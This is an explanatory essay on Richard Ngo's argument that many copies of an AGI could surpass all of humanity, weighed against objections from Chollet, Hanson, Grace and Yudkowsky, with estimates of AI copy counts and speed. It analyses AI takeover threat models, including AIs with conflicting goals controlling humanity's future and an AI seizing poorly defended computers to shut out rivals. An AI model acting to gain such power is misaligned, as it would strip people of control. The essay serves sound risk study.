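# Collective AGI: Richard Ngo on copying, speed and outthinking civilization

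## Ngo's argument that copies of an AI could surpass humanity

People often object to the idea of superintelligent AI on the grounds that great achievements come from whole civilizations, so no single mind could outthink one. The AI researcher François Chollet has made this argument, and the economist Robin Hanson has made another version of it.

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argued in 2020 that copies of an AI could surpass humanity. He starts from the fact that developers can copy an AI cheaply once they have trained it. If the AI is about as capable as a person, many copies could work together much as people do, so the relevant comparison is between humanity and the whole group of copies. Ngo calls such a group a collective AGI (artificial general intelligence).

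The argument is one step in a longer case that Ngo (2020) makes in *AGI safety from first principles*, which sets out the most compelling reasons he could find for thinking that AGI might threaten humanity's existence. The report has four main sections, one for each premise of what he calls the "second species" argument. Without a concerted effort to prevent it, he claims, there is a significant chance that people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, that those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, that their goals will conflict with human ones, and that they will end up in control of humanity's future. Humans would then be only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. The section on superintelligence defends the first premise, which Ngo ranks at the end of the report as the one he is most confident of.

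### What Ngo means by AGI

Ngo distinguishes two ways an AI can learn to do many tasks well. In the task-based approach, developers train it on each task, as they did with the systems that play Go and StarCraft. In the generalisation-based approach, the AI learns skills on some tasks and reuses them on new ones with little or no further training. His example was GPT-2, a language model that learned to predict the next word in a text and then set records on other language tasks. He places the two approaches on a spectrum.

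Ngo thinks task-based training should work well wherever data is plentiful, perhaps for most of the work in medicine, law and mathematics. He expects it to work poorly for jobs like running a company, because each decision depends on too much of the wider world to simulate well, and there are too few chief executives to learn from. He defines an AGI as an AI that generalises well enough to reach human-level performance on a wide range of tasks, including ones with as little training data as running a company.

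A thousand copies of an AGI could divide up a research project because each would be general enough to take any role in it, whereas copies of a Go program can only play more games of Go.

### The bar for superintelligence

Ngo starts with a definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* applies the word to any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in almost every field that matters. This definition doesn't specify how much better the mind must be, or how many humans it is compared with. Ngo settles both questions by defining a superintelligence as a system that does better than all of humanity could by coordinating globally, "unaided by other advanced AI".

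Ngo's definition sets a much higher bar than the one Bostrom first used. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) required an intellect much smarter than "the best human brains in practically every field", which compares it with individuals. Bostrom wrote that companies and the scientific community don't qualify, because they are not intellects and do worse than one person at many things. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. A machine that could beat every living person at everything would still not meet Ngo's definition if eight billion people working together could beat it. His definition therefore sets the bar that the objection about civilizations requires.

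Bostrom's book also has a category for groups, "collective superintelligence". *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, describes it as a system of smaller, interacting intellects that does especially well on tasks that divide into parallel parts. According to *are corporations superintelligent*, Bostrom keeps the term for hypothetical systems far more powerful than present human groups. Ngo instead compares the AI copies with a humanity better organised than it has ever been.

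The phrase about other advanced AI limits the comparison to people and their ordinary tools. If humanity could count AIs on its own side, each new system would raise the standard for the next, and no AGI could ever meet it, since humanity could always call on a copy of that same AGI. But because of this exclusion, meeting the standard is weaker evidence of who would prevail in a real conflict, where people might well have other AIs to help them.

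Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, later placed the threshold on a scale. He defines a t-AGI as a system that outperforms most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A 1-minute AGI would be better than most experts at answering questions about a short passage, a 1-day AGI at reviewing scientific papers, and a 1-month AGI at making new scientific discoveries. He extends the scale to groups with the (t,n)-AGI, which outperforms any group of n humans working together on tasks for time t. By superintelligence he typically means a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI.

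This notation doesn't include the number of copies. Ngo deliberately sets aside how much computing power the AI uses, so one enormous AI and a collective of a million could be at the same point on the scale. He expects that in most cases the hard part is being able to do a task at all, and that an AI that can do it will need only a negligible share of the world's computing power.

The one-year limit is more open to dispute. Civilizations accumulate knowledge over centuries, so a defender of the objection could say that a one-year contest leaves out what makes them formidable. Ngo thinks people can almost always break longer projects, such as the proof of Fermat's last theorem, into subtasks that do not require the full context. One commenter replied that gaining expertise, for instance in surgery or higher mathematics, takes longer than a year, and that an AI would have to match that too.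 That seems a fair point about the scale, but it weakens the comparison with humanity less, because both sides would start the year with whatever earlier centuries had written down.

### The argument in premises

Ngo writes in continuous prose, but his case comes apart into two claims with different support. One is about what a single AGI could become:

1. Researchers will eventually build AGIs.
2. Signal speed, brain size and evolutionary history hold human thinking back, and such limits would constrain an AI much less.
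3. So a single AGI could, in principle, become superintelligent.

The other is about the form superintelligence will take in practice, and what will drive it:

4. Duplicating an AGI is easy, and costs many times less than training it did.
5. AGIs can break a difficult task into subtasks, so a group of copies can carry out more complex tasks than the original could.
6. So people will, by default, deploy superintelligence as a collective AGI.
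7. Members of the collective can learn from each other and pass on their own discoveries, which lets the group solve harder problems than any member could.
8. AGIs will improve the training of their successors, which will do the same in turn.

Ngo's case that a single AGI could surpass people rests on comparisons with the brain. Transistors pass signals about four million times faster than neurons, and Ngo thinks a speed-up that large would let an AGI do years of human thinking in minutes or hours, even if it surpassed people in no other way. Brain size helps explain why humans are more capable than most animals, and he sees no reason a neural network couldn't be several orders of magnitude larger than a brain. Evolution has had little time to select for mathematical reasoning or language skills, so there should be easy improvements left to make.

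These are good reasons to expect an AI that far exceeds any one person, but weaker reasons to expect one that exceeds all of humanity combined. Ngo's figure for speed compares an AGI with a single human thinker, and he offers no calculation that extends the comparison to eight billion people. He is suitably modest in concluding only that it is difficult to deny the possibility in principle.

Ngo relies on speed only in this part of his argument and does not list it among the factors that would take AI from AGI to superintelligence. By default, he expects the usual causes of progress in AI to drive that transition, namely more computing power, better algorithms and better training data. He adds three factors that he expects to contribute much more as AIs become more capable: replication, cultural learning and recursive improvement. In an exchange about the report, he said that if he had to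 pick, he would call data, computing power and algorithms the larger advantage. He focused on the other three because they had been discussed less. Humans became smart through cultural evolution, he said, and the standard arguments about AI safety ignored this.

In machine learning, running a copy of a finished AI costs far less than training it, because training usually involves running many copies much faster than real work would require. In 2020, copying let people apply one AI to many tasks but did not widen the range of things it could do. Ngo expects that to change once AIs can plan. An AGI could build software too large for it to write alone by designing the parts, giving each to a copy and having other copies test the result.

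Cultural learning, the ability to learn from others and pass on one's own discoveries, is also part of Ngo's answer to the worry that copies might coordinate badly. He credits it with the rise of civilization over the last ten thousand years. He sees little reason to think humans have reached its peak, and suggests that an AGI's advantage over a human in cultural learning could be much larger than a human's over a chimpanzee.

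In *AGIs as collectives*, an essay from some months before the report, Ngo (2020) explains human success much as the objectors do. He writes that, from the chimpanzees' perspective, the problem was that millions of humans went through cultural evolution, which made the human collective far more intelligent, and not that any single human was intelligent enough to take over the world. Ngo thus accepts that humanity's power lies largely in the group, but unlike the objectors, he thinks AIs could form such a group too.

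### What makes a group of AIs a collective AGI

A collective AGI consists of many AIs that work together in ways comparable to a group of people. In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo describes two ways one could arise. Developers might train many agents in a shared environment, where cooperation could emerge because each agent has an incentive to cooperate. Or they might train a single AGI and then copy it to get more useful work from it. If the work involves finding new knowledge, letting the copies communicate makes them more efficient.

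Ngo distinguishes a collective AGI from a single AGI made of several modules. A developer trains a modular system as a whole, on one objective, and its modules are specialised parts that would be of limited use alone. The members of a collective are each generally intelligent, and each might have large-scale goals of its own. Ngo also distinguishes a collective AGI from Comprehensive AI Services, the engineer Eric Drexler's model of many linked AIs that complete tasks between them. Drexler's services differ because each has learned a different kind of task, whereas the members of a collective AGI are much alike and may begin as identical copies. Drexler argues that the task-based approach to training will scale up to superhuman performance on a range of complex tasks, but Ngo doubts it.

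It can be hard to tell whether a system is one AGI or many. A commenter on the essay argued that many real cases fall between the two, and proposed cutting every cable between two sets of computers to see whether both sides go on pursuing goals. Ngo concedes in the report that a single AGI might contain very intelligent modules, but he thinks it is unlikely to contain hundreds or thousands that are each generally intelligent, so he expects the distinction to be useful in practice.

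Collectives also have disadvantages. When Filan (2022) asked him in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* how important it is to think about collectives, Ngo began with the case for a single system. Training works very well when one feedback signal adjusts every part together, so one system should be more efficient than many systems trying to cooperate. In the essay, he had written that a person whose brain was doubled in size would be far cleverer than two ordinary people working together. A collective does have the advantage that its members can redesign the way they work together, which is much easier than redesigning a brain. But the main reason to expect collectives, he told Filan, is that copying a trained model is so cheap. His default expectation therefore depends on costs, and it would weaken if training one larger AGI turned out to be a better use of money than running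 many copies of a smaller one.

### Recursive improvement

Earlier writers on self-improving AI mostly pictured a single AGI "rewriting its own source code". Ngo instead describes a broader process of AIs advancing AI research, in which each generation of AGIs improves the training of the next.

Part of his reason is that if an AGI can be duplicated at will, there is no meaningful difference between improving "itself" and creating a successor that shares many of its properties. He also thinks the older picture fits modern AI badly. Almost all the work of making a neural network intelligent is done by an optimiser, the program that adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) during training. Even a superintelligent AGI would have a hard time making itself much cleverer by changing those weights directly, which Ngo likens to raising a person's intelligence through brain surgery. It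 would more probably change its architecture or training regime and then train much more. Human researchers make new AIs in much the same way, and Ngo thinks the process can count as recursive improvement even if they are still partly involved.

One reader questioned the surgery comparison because a neural network has access to all its own neurons, and no surgeon has comparable access. The objection may be right, but Ngo's definition does not depend on the comparison, because an AGI that learned to edit its own weights would still be an AI advancing AI research.

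If self-improvement is a form of retraining, it also faces obstacles that the older picture lacked. An AGI might want to be sure that its goals would survive the retraining, which would probably require solving many of the problems that AI safety researchers work on now. Ngo is therefore somewhat optimistic that the rest of the world could solve them first. Readers were less sure, and one pointed out that an AGI might not care whether its goals survived.

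His other concession is better supported. Even if an AGI can design better algorithms very fast, a shortage of computing power may delay retraining. Ngo still expects AIs to eventually become the main contributors to AI research, and recursive improvement to become the key driver of progress. He notes significant disagreement about how long it would take to get from AGI to superintelligence, and discusses the question briefly in the report's later section on control. Limited computing power also restricts copying, because chips used to retrain a successor cannot run more copies of the current AGI at the same time.

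## The objection that intelligence belongs to civilization, not to one mind

People who doubt that one mind could outthink a civilization often treat three claims as one. The first is that human intelligence lies mostly in society, so an isolated mind would achieve little however clever it was. The second is that self-improving systems keep running into bottlenecks, so they progress steadily instead of explosively. The third, Hanson's, is that innovation comes from all over an economy, which makes it unlikely that a single project could outgrow everyone else. Copying minds is a good answer to the first claim but a much weaker answer to the second. Hanson already accepts that copied minds could transform the world, so the dispute with him is mostly about who would have them.

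### Chollet's case against the isolated mind

In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, argued against the idea of a "seed AI", a first AI slightly better than humans at solving problems, which sets off recursive improvement and soon leaves them far behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who had coined the term "seed AI" in 1998, answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

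Chollet argues that intelligence depends on its situation. He doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, because it has built-in expectations about hands, a mouth and eyes. Children who grow up outside human culture don't develop human intelligence. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. On this view, most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and other people, and "our brains are modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves". An AI with a superhuman brain would therefore do about as well in the modern world as a smart person. In the AI Podcast Clips interview *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, Chollet says that Einstein became Einstein because a genius met a big problem at the right time,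 and that without the problem he would have stayed a patent clerk.

Chollet also points out that of the billions of human brains that have existed, none has designed an intelligence greater than its own. He concludes that no single brain can do it, and that future superhuman AIs won't be able to, "no more than any of us can".

Chollet writes that "It is civilization as a whole that will create superhuman AI", through the work of countless people over very long periods. He contrasts an individual with a society, but a million AGIs that divided up work, kept records and built on each other's results would be a society. Crivello makes this reply in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Once a seed AI exists, "nobody's talking of making only one of it", because its developers could almost instantly have a million more, which nobody can do with a very smart human. The blogger Oberbrunner points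 out that one language model already runs as thousands or millions of agents, and treats Chollet's picture of intelligence as a way forward for AI.

This seems right, although a society also needs an environment. Copies would start with most of what people have written down, but their owners would have to give them access to laboratories, factories and the practical knowledge that people pick up by working in them.

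*Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* lists a stronger version of the objection, that no number of AI duplicates could become smarter than all of humanity, given humanity's size and diversity. This doesn't follow from any limit on individuals, so someone who holds it has to explain why a society of humans would always get more out of its members than a society of AIs could.

### Yudkowsky's reply

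Yudkowsky disputes that the limits of individual humans apply to any individual mind. His reply doesn't rely on copying. He thinks it matters little whether people picture an AI as one agent or a hundred, as long as the whole behaves in a coherent, goal-directed way.

He usually tests an argument by applying it to chimpanzees. Nobody could have inferred from the smartest chimpanzees that humans would never walk on the Moon, so he thinks we shouldn't use the lives of very clever people to judge what a much larger or faster brain could do. He argues that humans all have nearly the same design, and that the differences between them cover a tiny part of the range of possible minds.

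He also offers counterexamples from games. Human skill at Go is a collective achievement, passed on through teaching and a vast record of past games. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed it after three days of playing against itself. In the chess match Kasparov versus the World, Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated in an online forum and were led by four chess masters.

These examples refute a general rule that no single system can outdo what civilization has achieved, but they don't help much in deciding which other problems resemble Go. A program can play itself over and over under fixed rules, but nobody can run a company or test a drug that way. Yudkowsky responds that Chollet should explain what makes designing AI different from winning at chess. This is fair, since Yudkowsky says he is judging only Chollet's arguments, not making the whole case for an intelligence explosion.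 But it means his reply answers an objection to superintelligence without showing that one AGI would become superintelligent.

Ngo and Hanson both think that humans pulled ahead of other primates largely by sharing culture. If so, the gap between humans and chimpanzees is better evidence for what a society of AIs could do than for what a lone AI could do.

Kasparov's victory is a problem for Ngo too, because if thousands of players add so little to four masters, thousands of copies might add little to one AGI. Yudkowsky blames the result on slow human speech, which makes people combine their efforts inefficiently. AIs might exchange information much faster. Chess is also unusually hard to divide up, because the players have to agree on one move at a time, whereas engineers designing an aircraft can work on separate parts.

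### Chollet's later views and the Riemann hypothesis

Chollet has since focused more on what intelligence is. His textbook chapter, Deep Learning with Python's *Future of AI*, defines it as a conversion ratio between the information a system has, from experience or built-in knowledge, and the range of new situations it can handle. By this definition, a system that needs an enormous amount of practice to gain a skill is not very intelligent, however skilled it becomes. To measure this, Chollet developed ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles that each follow their own unfamiliar rule. He reports that developers scaled up their basic language models by a factor of about 50,000 between 2019 and 2025, but scores on the original puzzles rose only from 0% to around 10%. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* describes his view that scaling alone has reached its limit and that the field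 is moving towards systems that adapt to new problems.

*Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, by Towell, quotes and disputes a post in which Chollet adds that the conversion ratio has an upper bound. Chollet compares raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder", and Towell takes him to mean that humans are already close to a perfect sphere. Machines will have more speed and better memory, but Chollet says people can mostly get those advantages from external tools. Towell objects that a notebook can store 500 variables but can't help a person think about more than a handful of them at once.

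If intelligence is the efficiency of turning experience into skill, copying adds none, because a million copies are exactly as efficient as one. But Ngo's bar for superintelligence is based on what a system can accomplish, and a million equally efficient workers can accomplish more than one. The point about external tools is also weakest when applied to copying, because a surgeon can look things up in a database, but no tool can give a hospital a second copy of the surgeon.

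A more recent test is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in November 2026 that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

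Much of this fits Chollet's view. Claude learned its mathematics from what people had written, Alpöge guided the approach, and other people had built the language that made the proof checkable. Chollet could reasonably call Claude another of civilization's tools. But his claim that "our environment, not our brain" is the bottleneck is hard to maintain here, because better thinking took the mathematics further than civilization had. Other mathematicians could read the same published work, but none had found a proof in 167 years. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

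The proof is weaker evidence about science in general, because mathematicians don't need a laboratory and a computer can check the answer. It also falls well short of Ngo's standard, because the people who had tried to prove the hypothesis were a very small part of humanity and weren't working as one team.

### Grace's version and the society of AIs

Katja Grace of AI Impacts made a related argument about power in her 2022 piece *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, a person of average intelligence in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob can do this because generations of people shared their discoveries and institutions let far more people coordinate. She argues that human-level intelligence without a culture produces almost nothing: "A piece of rope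 after millions of lifetimes."

So we should not expect an AI twice as clever as any human to produce technology twice as good. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it. An AI somewhat cleverer than von Neumann might contribute a lot to one research programme, but Grace sees no reason to think it would overtake human researchers in many fields by itself.

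Grace gives the obvious reply herself. She expects that greater intelligence won't produce accomplishments on the scale of a society "unless it is a society-scale entity", and a large enough collective AGI would be one. Her best guess is that AIs will easily beat humans at absorbing what humanity knows and at coordinating. If so, she adds, AIs are probably at least as likely to outperform people under her argument as under the usual one.

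The rest of her objection is about how society treats AIs, not what a collective of them could do if people let it. A person's power depends on having a job, legal rights and people who listen. If humans own the AIs and sell their work, the proceeds go to the owners and the discoveries mostly go to everyone. *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, a discussion of her essay, includes a reply that owners would have a massive incentive to set AGIs to work on improving themselves, to beat competitors. That seems plausible, but it describes owners gaining power through AIs, and it would take more argument to show that the AIs gain power of their own.

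Grace also argues that the right comparison is with humans who have the best available AI tools, which Ngo's definition of superintelligence excludes.

### Bottlenecks and linear progress

Chollet also argues that improving one part of a complex system only exposes a bottleneck somewhere else. His main example is science, which constantly improves itself. For instance, it produced the internet, which helps scientists exchange ideas faster. In AI Podcast Clips' *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he says that the resources going into science, such as the number of researchers, have grown exponentially, while progress has been roughly linear. If progress were exponential, he argues, important discoveries would be coming closer and closer together, and he doesn't think they are in physics, biology or medicine.

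He gives several reasons for this. The first people in a field make the easiest discoveries. Later researchers have more to learn before they can contribute, and they have more colleagues to keep up with. The easy experiments have been done, so new ones need more expensive equipment.

Copying alone doesn't answer this argument, because science is already a large and growing society of minds. A million copies of a good researcher would be a million more researchers, and Chollet argues that adding researchers has not made progress accelerate. Copying does remove one of his obstacles. As Yudkowsky notes in the MIRI reply, every new human has to learn from scratch, whereas a copy starts with the original's knowledge. But copying doesn't make particle accelerators cheaper, shorten clinical trials, or restore the supply of easy discoveries.

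Critics have mostly attacked the claim that progress is linear. Yudkowsky points to world GDP, which has grown exponentially. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone seldom explains a person's influence. But he thinks science has been accelerating because people use its results to make more progress. He adds that simulating a larger and faster population of average humans would speed up discovery.

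The two sides are partly measuring different things. Economic output can grow exponentially while each discovery takes more researchers than the last, if the number of researchers keeps growing. Scientific progress also has no natural unit, and the choice of scale affects whether growth looks linear. An economy that grows by the same percentage every year grows exponentially in dollars but linearly on a logarithmic scale. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that scientific progress has been linear in recent history, but he blames human bureaucracies and wouldn't expect a unified agent to have that problem. A collective of copies might well need its own bureaucracies.

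His better point is that a bottleneck can slow progress without stopping it. He imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but still have to wait for their computers. Progress might then be only 50 times faster, he guesses, which would still be an enormous change. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is more precise about what an explosion would require. It shows that growth can head towards infinity in a finite time only if the time to complete one round of improvement rapidly approaches zero. It also identifies growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. If each new generation of AI needs a long training run, extra copies may make each round more productive without making it much shorter.

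In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) describes a report that Anthropic commissioned from METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. With substantial uncertainty, it attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI's help in developing code. Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence, so outsiders can't check the estimate. The estimate is a reason to doubt that bottlenecks will hold AI research to a constant pace, but one faster year doesn't show that the acceleration will continue.

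Bottlenecks may matter more in the wider economy. The economist Charles Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来* ("AI and our economic future"), compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Even if machines do some tasks extremely fast, the tasks that slower humans still do will hold back total output. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and Jones thinks growth could exceed 5% if AI eventually takes over almost all the weak links. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, believe an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they call economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4–5% is more reasonable.

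These arguments are about how fast AI will advance, so they count most against Ngo's expectation that recursive improvement will drive progress. They are much weaker as reasons to think AI will never surpass humanity, because linear progress can still exceed a fixed level of ability, and slow experiments would also hold back eight billion coordinated humans.

Chollet now seems to want AI that improves itself. Summify's summary of his plans for his laboratory, Ndea, describes an approach that prioritises recursive self-improvement and aims to take humans out of the loop. This is compatible with his essay, in which he did not deny that AI could improve itself, only that this would lead to an intelligence explosion.

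### Hanson's objection to a single winner

Hanson set out his objection in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). ("Foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself very suddenly.) He imagines UberTool, a company that develops tools for making better tools. It plans to keep its main improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

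The closest real case Hanson knows is Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team showed the public its first computer mouse in 1968, along with video conferencing and hypertext. Hanson considers this close to an ideal test, and says the team came nowhere near taking over anything. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation is that useful tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ideas, and those small insights usually come from a large community of builders and users.

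Hanson makes the same case in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, in a passage that Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. He describes a small team with one AI that finds a powerful new design, keeps it secret and overtakes the rest of the world within days to months. He compares this scenario to a "super-villain comic book plot" and gives 15 reasons to doubt it, including that AI architecture has mattered only modestly to performance and that most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses.

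Hanson's objection doesn't depend on the limits of one mind. His book is mostly about a world full of "ems", software emulations of human brains that their owners can copy and run at high speed, and he expects that world's economy to grow extraordinarily fast. He keeps to the general forecast in a later post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, where he expects a transition sometime in the next few centuries. After it, the world economy may double every few months or faster, compared with about every fifteen years now. Hanson and Ngo both expect copied minds to be enormously productive, but they disagree about whether one group of them could get far ahead of everyone else.

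That depends partly on who owns the copies. If one company had the only AGI and enough chips to run it millions of times, it could have its own large community of builders and users, which Engelbart lacked. Hanson's point about small insights would then have much less force. If many companies ran copies, AIs could do most of the world's research without any company pulling far ahead.

It also depends on how far advances leak. Hanson thinks the winners of the farming and industrial transitions were less dominant than those of earlier transitions, mainly because information had become much leakier. Copying could increase or reduce leakage. A company whose research staff are copies doesn't lose secrets when employees change jobs, but a rival that steals the trained weights gets the entire staff at once.

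Rivals with their own copies would reduce a leader's advantage even if nothing leaked. In the debate, Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list of factors that make competition more or less equal, but gave most weight to how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. If this happens quickly, a small lead could grow quickly too. He also suggested that an AI which took over poorly defended computers might defend them against other AIs, leaving rivals with nowhere to run their copies. If no competitor pulled ahead in these ways, a collective AGI could meet Ngo's bar and still be unable to dominate its rivals.

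## How much extra thinking copies and speed provide

Whether a collective AGI could reach Ngo's bar depends partly on how much thinking its members could do and how much progress that thinking would produce. Ngo's case for fast AIs in *AGI safety from first principles* rests on transistors passing signals four million times faster than neurons. If an AI also thought four million times faster than a human, it would do about 7.6 years of human thinking in one minute.

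### Signal speed and thinking speed

Signal speed is a poor guide to thinking speed because a thought takes a huge number of signals. A language model writes in tokens, words or pieces of words. To produce each token, the chips run a long series of calculations, one layer of the network after another. If the network has 70 billion weights, the chips may have to fetch all of them from memory before starting the next token. A brain's neurons are slow, but billions of them work at once and each keeps its own connections.

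*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that AIs could think 10,000 times faster than people even if chips needed a thousand operations to match a single neural spike. The estimate compares transistors, which switch billions of times a second, with the fastest neurons, which fire about a hundred times a second. The thousand isn't meant as a prediction, but the result depends on it, and the advantage would disappear at ten million operations per spike.

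*The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (Ngo, 2022) again compared neural networks with brains, and a reader of the online version challenged the comparison. The reader pointed out that smarter models are usually larger and that larger models usually run more slowly. Language models then took about 50 milliseconds per token, which the reader considered close to human speed, so AGI might think no faster than people, or even ten times slower. Ngo called this a very fair point and rewrote the claim to rely on better algorithms. He replied that even if the first AGIs are slow, developers will later get the same performance from smaller models that run much faster. This claim is weaker than the one about transistors because the speed comes some time after the first AGI.

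Faster chips help too. According to *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024), a specialised chip in 2024 could run one copy of a 70-billion-weight model at 300 tokens a second. This is 15 times the speed the reader had in mind, and perhaps a hundred times as fast as people talk. But tokens per second may overstate the advantage, because people leave most of their thinking out of what they say, whereas many AIs now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

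Comparing how long a whole job takes is more useful. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, mentions a project in which AI translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. One programmer would probably need years. But extra speed helps little with tasks the AI can't do, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people finish in hours or days.

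Estimates can also count speed twice, as Cole Wyeth, who later co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, pointed out in a comment on devrandom's post. If developers call a system human-level because of what it achieves in a given time, its speed has already helped it qualify. An AI that needs a hundred attempts to match one of a person's isn't effectively a hundred times faster than that person.

### How many copies the chips could run

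The case for large numbers of copies is stronger, because it follows from the way developers train AIs. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens of text. One copy working at 40 tokens a second would take almost 12,000 years to process that many. A developer who wants to finish within months therefore needs enough chips to do the work of tens of thousands of copies at once, and even more because learning from a token takes about three times as much computation as producing one. The developer still has those chips when training ends and can use them to run copies of the AI.

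Running copies together is also efficient because a chip that has fetched a weight from memory can use it to compute many copies' next tokens at once. The chip's total output can therefore be far higher than the speed of any single copy on it.

devrandom used these facts to estimate how many AGIs a developer could run on the day that training finished. Meta's cluster had about 24,000 chips, and each could produce about 2,000 tokens a second in total, so the cluster could produce 48 million. At 40 tokens a second per copy, that is enough for 1.2 million copies.

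The figures describe a 2024 model that was well short of AGI, and devrandom assumes that the ratios would hold for a more capable one. This assumption has some support. As one commenter noted, a model with ten times as many weights takes ten times as much compute to run, but it also takes ten times as much to train on the same data, so the developer would need a correspondingly larger cluster. Developers usually train larger models on more data too, which would raise the number of copies. The estimate depends more on the assumption that an AGI writing 40 tokens a second could keep up with one human worker. If it had to write ten times as many, the cluster would replace 120,000 workers.

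Estimates from 2026 are higher. Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, consider AIs that match experts at AI research and cost about as much to run as current systems. They calculate that one leading developer's present computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

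The number of copies would also keep growing. Genewein and colleagues multiply three annual growth rates: about 1.5 times for computing power per dollar, 2.5 times for spending on hardware, and 3 times for the efficiency of algorithms. The product is about 11, which they round down to 10. If all the extra capacity went into running copies of the same AI, 1.2 million copies would become 8 billion in a little under four years. They also cite an estimate that the AI population could grow 25-fold each year, in which case it would take less than three years.

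These trends may not last, and hardware spending can't grow by 2.5 times a year forever. Even if spending doesn't grow, Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a fixed AI workload to fall by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They add that developers may use much of the new capacity for larger models or research, which would leave fewer copies than the trends imply.

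One of devrandom's readers objected that a million copies is not many beside eight billion people, and asked why, if AI research were the most valuable thing for a million AGIs to do, far more people weren't already doing it. devrandom answered that an AGI, as the post defines it, would be well above the average person, and that most people are busy keeping civilization going while the copies could all work on one goal. This seems right, since very few people could do AI research even if someone paid them to, whereas every copy of a good AI researcher is another good AI researcher. But the answer doesn't indicate how much the extra researchers would achieve.

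### From thinking to progress

Economists have a standard model for this. It treats progress as the product of research effort and what researchers already know:

rate of progress = θ × L^λ × A^φ

A is the level of technology, which in AI research usually means the quality of the algorithms. L is the amount of research labour, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) expresses the parallel penalty. Doubling the number of researchers doubles progress if λ is 1, but increases it by only about 41% if λ is 0.5, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. When φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement takes more effort than the last.

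Researchers who think s times faster do s days of work in one ordinary day, and each of those days of work can build on the one before. So if everything they rely on speeds up too, speed multiplies progress by s, and the parallel penalty applies only to the number of copies, N. For a given level of technology, the rate of progress is then proportional to s × N^λ.

Suppose one developer runs a million copies at human speed, and another runs a thousand copies at a thousand times human speed. Both get the same total thinking, but they make progress at different rates. The table gives each rate as a multiple of one human-speed researcher's.

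| λ | 1,000,000 copies at human speed | 1,000 copies at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 31,600 |
| 0.75 | 31,600 | 178,000 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

With a λ of 0.5, a developer would lose nothing by shutting down 99 of every 100 copies if the rest could then run ten times faster. Ngo's retreat on speed therefore weakens his case more than it first appears to, because many slow copies are a poor substitute for fewer fast ones.

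The parallel penalty also applies to people, and it reduces the larger group's output more. If progress were proportional to the amount of thinking, 1.2 million copies would each have to think about 6,700 times as fast as a person to keep up with eight billion people. With a λ of 0.5, they would need to think only about 82 times as fast. This calculation overstates humanity's research capacity by counting everyone as a researcher as good as the AI. It also assumes that the copies suffer no worse a penalty than people do, which could be false if the copies all tend to make the same mistakes.

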